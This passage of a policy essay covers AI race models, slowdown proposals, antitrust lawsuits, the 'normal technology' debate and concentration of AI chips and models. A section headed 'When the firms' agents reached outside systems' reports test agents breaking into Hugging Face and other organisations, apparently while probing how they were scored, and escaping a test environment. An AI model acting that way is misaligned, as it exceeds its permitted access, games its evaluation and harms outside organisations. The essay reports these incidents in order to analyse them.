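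Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages describe a hypothetical race, and the highest ones depend on an extreme assumption. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its competitor's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. It is hard to imagine Google's managers feeling that way about Anthropic, though some officials might come closer to feeling that way about a hostile country.

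The model also leaves out much of what could slow a real company down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader proposed adding a government regulator, and another comment suggested that teams would need some safety just to make AI that works in the real world. For example, customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. In the model, precautions only hold a team back, but in practice they help it win to the extent that customers want safety.

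The model also omits the possibility that a team misjudges its risk. Each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and a larger lead never makes the leader less careful. In the race ending, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders press on as their lead grows. They have convinced themselves that their quick fixes worked, which is probably a more realistic way for a company to go wrong than knowingly accepting a large risk of extinction.

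### One supervised project or several competitors

If extra teams add danger, governments might want fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues say that encouraging groups to merge would be the most useful way to influence the number of teams. Their model implies that a single team would choose complete safety, because it would have no rivals to outrun.

The American industry is moving away from having one clear leader. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revised the story of OpenBrain because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. OpenBrain would therefore have much less time to investigate a suspicious model than in the original story, where its nearest rival was two months behind.

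But merging the American companies would not end the race, because China would still be in it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, considered such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They expected a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but they were unsure how it would affect the race with China. A single project could pool resources and extend its lead, or it could alarm China into trying harder. They were also unsure whether a single project would better protect its models from theft. They tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project.

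In the race model, a merger might not even improve safety. If five teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is about 67 percent. If four of them merge under a government, leaving two teams, and national rivalry raises enmity to 1, the chance is still about 67 percent.

Readers can't use the model to judge whether a merger is worth its political risks, because it counts any safe AI as a success for its builder, however the builder uses it. The slowdown ending carries the same political risk as the single government project in Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves. OpenBrain's committee members can read one another's requests, but nobody outside the committee has an AI good enough to check what they are told.

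Keeping several companies equally capable, as Cotra considered, has the opposite drawback. In the model, when capabilities are public and the two best teams are tied, the winner has no lead and its safety level is zero. The arrangement that best protects people from a powerful company is therefore the most dangerous one in the model, unless something other than a lead gives the companies time to work on safety.

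A treaty could provide that time without a merger. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal from a group that includes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The proposal calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The companies would still compete, but at a pace that governments could follow.

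The hard part is checking that the other side has slowed down. *AI 2027* discusses several methods. Inspectors could confirm that AI chips are switched off, which is simple but very costly. Tamper-resistant devices could instead report what each chip is doing, so that useful work could continue. Either country might hide a data centre, but if it held only 5 percent of the computing power used before, research there would run at roughly 5 percent of the earlier speed. A small amount of cheating would therefore take a long time to give the cheater an advantage. In December 2027, the countries in the story have much of the technology they need for such a deal, but they fail to agree because neither trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in.

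### When the firms' agents reached outside systems

In 2026, some leading firms lost control of AI agents on a much smaller scale. During a test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency.

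The Hugging Face case closely resembles one part of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's training also rewards high scores and its models learn to pursue them in ways the company never intended. But trying to understand the scoring is very different from planning to take over a company, and people discovered the break-in within days.

It is less clear that rivalry caused these failures. A company with no competitors could also set up a test incorrectly. Blaming rivalry would require evidence that it led a firm to skip a precaution it would otherwise have taken, for example to meet a release date. The incidents do show why such precautions matter, because the firms couldn't reliably contain the agents they already had.

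OpenAI's response is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the model. It paused some of its training in August, and in late September Fortune reported a second pause after agents escaped from a test environment again. A company that believed any delay would let a rival win would not be expected to stop on its own. Real companies get warnings they can learn from, and they have to answer to angry victims and worried governments. The model leaves this out because its only disaster comes at the end of the race. Still, the August pause lasted only two weeks, which is easier for a firm to accept than the years that some researchers want.

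### Firms that ask for help slowing down

Some of the strongest evidence for the model comes from people inside the companies. In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

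Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September. After three years working on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa report in the Indian Express that he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" and that some current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of his warning. As they read it, the race as a whole can be irresponsible even if each company thinks of itself as responsible.

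Coxon knew how two competing firms worked, and people still employed at one of them partly supported his account. His testimony is good evidence that employees feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, since people in a laboratory can disagree about that as much as anyone else. Company leaders also have a motive to blame competition, because doing so excuses a decision they could have made differently.

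On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the companies to cooperate on a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested this solution in 2013, reasoning that no team loses its place if every team agrees to be more careful. But an agreement changes a team's choices only if that team can trust the others to keep it. The four public statements gave the companies no way to check on one another and did not bind Meta or any Chinese firm.

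Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that Anthropic kept developing more advanced systems while it prepared to sell shares to the public at a possible value of $1.4 trillion. That looks hypocritical, but a company that sincerely wanted a slower race and feared slowing down alone would behave the same way.

### The exemption and the lawsuits

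American competition law is an obstacle to any such agreement. A company is free to release fewer products or improve them more slowly, but it generally may not agree with its rivals that they will all do so. Amodei recognised this difficulty in his essay and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them.

AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration described the request as an attempt to dig a moat, a business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out.

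How well the charge fits depends on whom a slowdown would bind. If only the leaders slowed down, newcomers could catch up and the leaders' advantage would shrink. If the leaders persuaded the government to hold everyone to the same pace, they would keep their lead with less effort and could spend less on research while charging the same prices. A narrow exemption could reduce that risk if it covered only safety tests and limits on the most dangerous research, required a public official to be present, and barred discussion of prices. The companies asked for a broad exemption, which made the suspicion more reasonable.

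On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. Huamani reports that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They object to the firms choosing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety.

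The plaintiffs' remedy assumes that a firm can restrain itself while its competitors go ahead, but the race model implies that it can't. They also have to show that the companies made an agreement, and an essay followed by three approving replies might show only that four people had the same opinion. If the companies never slowed down, the plaintiffs will struggle to show that subscribers lost anything.

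The case was still going in mid-November. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI had tried to separate from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to private arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate. That ruling did not decide whether an illegal agreement existed.

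On 12 November, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued the same four companies and Meta in a San Francisco court because the companies were not slowing down enough. Tom's Guide reports that the groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. Such an order would address the firms' fear of falling behind one another, because none of the five could gain by ignoring it. It would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the American companies could still argue that stopping would let China take the lead.

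## The view that competition, governments and slow adoption limit the firms

Both lawsuits treat the leading AI firms as powerful enough to harm millions of people. Other writers think such accounts overstate what the firms can do, because customers can leave a firm, governments can stop it, and most organisations take years to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that adoption is slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Each argument can hold even if the others fail, since a firm with no serious competitor, for example, still has to obey a court.

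### Models that customers can replace

A firm has little power over customers who can easily leave. Narayanan and Akash Kapur (a fellow at the think tank New America, not Sayash Kapoor) write in *Up the Stack* (July 2026) that AI customers can currently do so. Like von Thun, they observe that the leading models are much alike. They add that any developer can change its prices at will, and they expect competition to push the price of using a model down toward the cost of running it.

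Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $2 on computing to produce a million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. The first charges $10. The second charges $9 and takes its customers, so the first drops to $8, and they keep cutting prices until neither can go lower without losing money. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and in theory two sellers are enough to remove the profit. A developer in that position would also struggle to impose unfair terms, because its customers would switch to its rival.

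Even a single seller may have to behave well if others could easily enter the market. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). It requires that a newcomer can enter quickly and leave without losing its investment, a condition AI only partly meets. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that the core techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. But a company that spends billions of dollars training a model can't recover the money if the model disappoints. Firms that follow the leaders cheaply therefore pose a more credible threat of entry than firms that try to overtake them.

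Some people who recommend open-weight models have a commercial interest in them. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, says companies must own the "means of production" in AI, and Sridhar Vembu of Zoho agrees, according to *Who owns intelligence?* in the Financial Express. The newspaper advises companies to adapt open-weight models, build on their own data and stay free to switch. Palantir and Zoho both sell business software, so they gain if customers treat the model as a cheap, replaceable part and spend their money on the software around it.

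Advice that companies should protect their freedom to leave an AI supplier may still be good, but it counts against the strongest form of the competition argument, because companies wouldn't need it if leaving were always easy. Many do seem to be protecting that freedom. A chart published with *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) puts the share of large companies using three or more families of models at 81 percent, up from 68. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when to change it, but TechTarget's *Rethink the AI stack* warns that the company's own staff are then responsible for all of the security.

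Narayanan and Kapur themselves give the best reply to the competition argument. They expect developers to escape low prices by moving "up the stack", which means selling finished applications, working inside customers' operations and deliberately making it hard to leave. An insurer might let one developer's agents handle its claims for three years. By then the agents would have access to dozens of internal systems, and the staff would have built their routines around them. Even if the insurer could replace the model in an afternoon, it might need a year to replace everything attached to it. Von Thun raises the same concern about personal agents.

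One test of the argument would be a sharp price rise for customers who had relied on a developer's agents for several years. If most of them left within months, competition would be limiting the developer, as the argument's defenders claim, but if they complained and paid, the developer would have the kind of power that von Thun describes.

Even a successful test would not rule out a coup by a company's leaders. Customers can switch only between models that are for sale, and Forethought and Cotra worry most about the model a company keeps for itself.

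### What governments can withhold

AI firms depend on governments more than earlier internet companies did, because so much of their business is physical. A data centre needs land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and its owner can't move it abroad when the law changes. Its chips may cross several borders, each with its own trade rules. Governments are also large customers. A US president can use emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, or label a company a security risk to government supply chains, as the US government did with Anthropic.

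According to this argument, the darker scenarios end in harm only because the officials in them react too late or too weakly. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about AI risk stories in general and cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would respond seriously. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Governments have since responded in other ways, but the order itself gives little reason for confidence, because one president could cancel it in a day.

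Narayanan and Kapoor have stronger evidence from older industries. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore most of the cost of accidents. The race ended when regulation made the companies pay for them. In the more recent case of self-driving cars, Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving business. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records contributed to these results. If so, caution can help a company win, contrary to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

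Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only four car companies, which is a small sample, and one of them, Tesla, still faces lawsuits. It is also easy to tell who is responsible when a car hits someone. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' algorithms cause, and regulators were slow to act. Subtly biased advice, like the advice Apex AI gave its council, would be at least as hard to trace as those harms.

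They also exclude military AI from their analysis, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out most of what matters in a coup. All four of Forethought's routes to power rely on weapons or armed forces, and the race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a military build-up.

The main objection to relying on the state is that it may be powerful but clumsy. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a US federal government that can issue emergency orders but finds ordinary policymaking hard, after decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, observes that regulatory institutions built for slower technological change struggle to keep up. Such a government could close a company overnight and still be unable to provide the ongoing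 supervision that the gradual takeover in the Apex story called for.

Officials may also not want to restrain a firm. By nonplus's estimates, an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. The company's dependence on the government does nothing to prevent such an alliance and may encourage it.

The most informative test of whether governments can limit these firms would be a serious conflict with one whose AI the government already needs for defence or administration. If officials ordered that firm to do something expensive and it obeyed, the case that governments can limit the firms would look much stronger. Forcing a supplier they could replace within a month would be far weaker evidence.

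### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but did so slowly and under human control. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They separate progress in AI into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws gradually adjust. A breakthrough speeds up the first stage and may leave the others almost unchanged.

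Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had still done little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

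Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

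More recent evidence also shows a gap between what AI can do and what organisations can trust it with. In April 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

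The same post describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. The agent forgot where its login details were stored and invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A person had to fix one of these two mistakes.

According to figures collected by the newsletter Big Technology, 55.9 percent of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but only 13 percent of chief information officers thought it had brought their organisation significant or transformational value. Low reported value is weaker evidence of a limit on the technology firms than it seems, because a company can come to depend on a supplier well before its own profits rise.

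If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has time to notice failures and correct them. They expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory. They also expect more and more people to work on specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Here they disagree directly with Drago and Laine, who think firms will stop needing people.

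### Where slow adoption gives no protection

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the May 2026 essay that a criminal does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A hospital could not accept software that makes things up, as the AI did with the phone number in the App Store experiment, but a spammer submitting a thousand apps would hardly care.

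An AI developer is in a similar position to the attacker, because it can use its own models as soon as they work. The takeover in *AI 2027* begins inside OpenBrain, and a chief executive who wanted secret help with strategy or hacking wouldn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to modernise. Slow adoption would delay the stages that need factories and robots, which could be valuable, but it would not prevent the first stages.

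*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The first years of a normal and an abnormal technology could look alike, so average economic growth in 2026 cannot show which kind AI is.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example is recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI. On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will regularly test for recursive self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Those results come from two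 case studies, and companies have since released stronger models.

If agents with little human help began to produce original research that experts accepted, one of the arguments for the framework would fail. The rest would depend on what happened next outside the laboratory. Narayanan expects that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His critics would be right if hospitals, factories and armies changed within months of such a milestone.

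The framework offers no reassurance about the slower kinds of harm. Webb's paper cuts and von Thun's gatekeepers don't need a sudden leap, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power become more important if AI is a normal technology. They also allow that a company could become so large that its carelessness "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

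### How restrictions could concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the catastrophic scenarios most sharply for the policies that follow from them. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence might let only a few closely watched organisations build advanced AI, by requiring licences, banning open-weight models or restricting chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons, and argue that they would reduce competition and leave more power with the remaining companies. The safer ending of *AI 2027*, which concentrates computing power in OpenBrain, fits their description.

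They also think having fewer models would make society more fragile. In the 2000s, a single computer worm could spread around the world because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a model used by thousands of applications could do similar damage. And if only a few companies had advanced models, only their employees could study those models closely enough to find the flaws.

In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions would have to grow, because they see no equivalent in AI to uranium enrichment, a physical process that nuclear inspectors can monitor. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would therefore have to control open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a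 programmer who had released such software. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails rather than try to stop a model from ever writing one. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also support early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, measures that people who fear superintelligence can support too.

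The two camps disagree about a last group of proposals, including open-weight releases and several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

Supporters of restriction answer that approval before release is ordinary practice for dangerous products. An article in Lawfare gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which approves a new aircraft before it may fly. The example supports both sides, because approval has helped make flying very safe but two companies build most of the world's large airliners. The enormous cost of designing an airliner probably explains that concentration better than the cost of approval does.

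The criticism does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out. Requiring only the largest developers to disclose their internal tests would not keep any small company out of the market. Requiring every developer to have a licence, or banning open-weight models, would be much more likely to protect the leading firms.

Kapoor and Narayanan also understate the physical obstacle to the spread of advanced AI, since very few manufacturers make advanced chips. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and reply that publicly available models are still at most a few months behind the best ones. They therefore think nonproliferation can delay that spread by only a few months, which they would use to strengthen defences. But if automated research ever multiplies a short lead as Cotra fears, a few months would be enough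 for one company to get far ahead of everyone else, including the people building the defences.

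## How concentrated control of AI is, and which way it is moving

A company's ability to turn a short lead into lasting control depends partly on who holds the chips, data centres and models now. A handful of firms hold most of the hardware, and their share has grown, but the best model rarely stays the best for more than a few months. Both findings are harder to interpret because firms that compete for customers often own part of one another or rent one another's hardware.

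### Chips and data centres

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5 percent of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026 and Google supplied 25.4 percent, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Chip makers seldom publish exact sales, so in most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. These shares are for the companies that design the chips. Manufacturing is more concentrated, because TSMC makes the leading chips of both Nvidia and Google.

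Nvidia's share of AI computing may fall. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan added up the computing deals that leading AI developers had announced for the coming years. His first tally gave Nvidia 39 percent, down from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. His revised tally, reported in Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026), gives Nvidia 28 percent, custom chips developed with Broadcom 23, AMD 18, Amazon 16 and Google 14. The deals are measured in gigawatts of electricity, and some of the announced projects may never be finished.

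Nvidia's CUDA software also looks less able to keep customers from switching to other chips. One AI developer said that getting models to run on AMD's chips now took three days, down from six to twelve months a year earlier, because newer AI models did the engineering. This is only one customer's report, but if others find the same, one of the main obstacles to leaving Nvidia will largely disappear.

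Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google has the largest share, with around 25 percent of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's total comes from chips it designed, while the others rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

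Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware behind their models. The 71 percent is therefore a better measure of how many other companies depend on the five owners than of how much AI the owners build.

Their spending plans will make it harder for anyone else to catch up. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at as much as $828 billion across five companies: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The first four companies' combined plans rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

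Not all of that money buys AI hardware. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. The firms also can't keep raising the total indefinitely. In the third quarter, all five firms except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

### One index, three different answers

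Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's market share in percent and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600, while four firms with 10 percent each add 400. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

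Cloud computing has the best data. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to figures from Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds Oracle and Alibaba with 4 percent each, SpaceX with 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 each. The calculation is:

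26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 49

These add up to 1,342. The remaining 24 percent belongs to firms with about 2 percent each or less, which together add at most about 50. The cloud market therefore scores a little under 1,400, well below the American threshold.

It has also become slightly less concentrated. A year earlier, the three leaders had 29, 20 and 13 percent, which gives an index of 1,410 rather than 1,293. The index fell mainly because Google gained on Amazon. The three leaders' combined share fell by only one point, from 62 to 61 percent, so small providers gained very little.

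The cloud figure probably understates concentration in AI, because AI services make up only about a third of the cloud market. The rest includes ordinary work such as storing payroll records, which dozens of companies can do. Far fewer can supply a developer that needs a hundred thousand of the newest chips in one place. For AI chips, the shares of Nvidia and Google alone give a concentration index of about 4,550.

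The market for AI models is harder to measure, because there are no reliable figures for every developer's share of sales. The computing power each developer uses can serve as a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five leading developers, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
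|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceX's xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

By this measure, the model market is highly concentrated, but so is any market with only five firms, because five equal shares give an index of 2,000. If these developers used only 70 percent of the computing power that goes into models, and hundreds of small developers used the rest, the index would fall to about 1,090. The estimates are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI.

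A company accused of monopoly will argue for a wider definition of its market than its accusers will, because a wider definition makes its market share smaller. Market shares also don't measure how easily customers can switch.

### How long a lead lasts

The strongest evidence against lasting control is how quickly the best model changes. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 came second, with a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

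Those stays at the top are measured for each model, so a company that replaces its own best model starts a new stay without losing its lead. More frequent releases also shorten each stay, even if the distance between companies remains the same. The turnover shows that no model stays at the top for long, but it is weaker evidence that the companies are changing places.

Open-weight models also limit the leaders. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A developer can therefore charge extra for a new ability for about four months before someone publishes an open-weight model with similar test scores. Companies that need only that ability can then download the open-weight model and run it themselves, or rent it from the cheapest cloud provider.

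Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. In a review of 2025's findings, Epoch AI reported that by the end of that year, the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable models. Prices were falling so quickly that Epoch AI expected any existing ability to become very cheap soon.

These measures all cover only models people can test, so they miss any that a company keeps for itself. Public tests may also make the open-weight lag look shorter than it is, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. The lag will stay short only while a few companies keep publishing their best work. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo, but any of these companies could stop.

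A cheap, year-old model is good enough to draft letters or sort invoices, but it is much less useful to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest one. Falling prices therefore weaken the leading firms' hold over ordinary customers more than they weaken those firms' advantage in areas such as hacking, where being slightly ahead matters.

### Rivals that own and supply one another

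Ties between the firms are the best evidence that control is becoming more concentrated, but the index doesn't capture them because it treats each firm as independent. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed another $105 billion for its data centres, as Guggenberger points out in the Los Angeles Times. Nvidia also plans to invest $10 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic goes public. Over three quarters, Nvidia spent 58 percent of the cash from its operations on acquisitions and shares in other companies, according to NDTV Profit's account of Cembalest's report.

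A stake in a competitor weakens the incentive to compete. Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of a model developer and wins over one of the developer's customers, who is worth $100 in profit to either company. The cloud company gains $100 but loses $15 through its stake. The effect is small, and the customer is still worth winning. It becomes more serious when the cloud company also sets what the developer pays for computing and can see how fast the developer's business is growing.

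Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and now rents capacity from SpaceX as well. All three sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic can move some work between them, so it is better protected than a developer with a single supplier, but it needs computing power more than any of the three needs Anthropic.

Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face would extend its reach from chips to the site where developers find open-weight models. The $12.93 billion deal was announced in September, and Shivam reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to all makes of chip. If it wanted to favour its own hardware, it could do so without removing anything from the site, for example by ensuring that every popular model came with instructions and software that worked best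 on Nvidia chips, while AMD's versions arrived a few weeks later.

Apple's agreement with Google removes a possible competitor in a different way. Nearly all smartphones run either Google's Android or Apple's iOS, and Google's technology will now underlie the built-in AI on both. Apple still runs the models on its own devices and servers, so Google does not automatically see what iPhone users ask, and Apple could choose another supplier later. But even with its money and engineers, Apple decided it was better to use a rival's model than to rely on its own, which suggests that it is very hard to catch up with the leading developers.

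### Google's two defeats and the open inquiries

US courts have twice found that Google held an illegal monopoly, first in online search and then in advertising technology. The search case shows how slowly antitrust law works. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini app, but let it keep the Chrome browser. One of his reasons was that generative AI had brought Google new competition. In 2026, another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business, although outside monitoring will follow.

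In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two critics of the decisions not to break up Google. Barry Lynn, who heads the Open Markets Institute, called the judges' decisions cowardice, although he thinks the lawsuits kept Google from making other large acquisitions. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton blames the government's lawyers more than the judges. Google argued that its advertising systems would be extremely hard to separate, and the government had no engineers ready to show otherwise. Kshirsagar finds that argument odd because Google promotes Gemini's ability to rewrite software.

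His explanation is more useful than Lynn's because it gives the government something to do differently next time. Better engineers would not solve the problem of speed, though. The search case took almost five years to reach a remedy, and by then the search market had begun to change.

Regulators are now looking at AI more directly. At the start of December 2026, the Justice Department was making inquiries about Nvidia and Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and has begun to compete with them in data-centre chips (Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026). Neither inquiry had produced a decision.

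European officials were examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face neutral, and ten civil society organisations had asked for a full investigation. They may not get one, because the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in European sales, and Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year in total. In 2024, the EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that was also below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged the EU's right to do so. An EU court was due to rule on 16 December. If Nvidia wins, the EU will find it harder to review the purchase of a small company with an important position.

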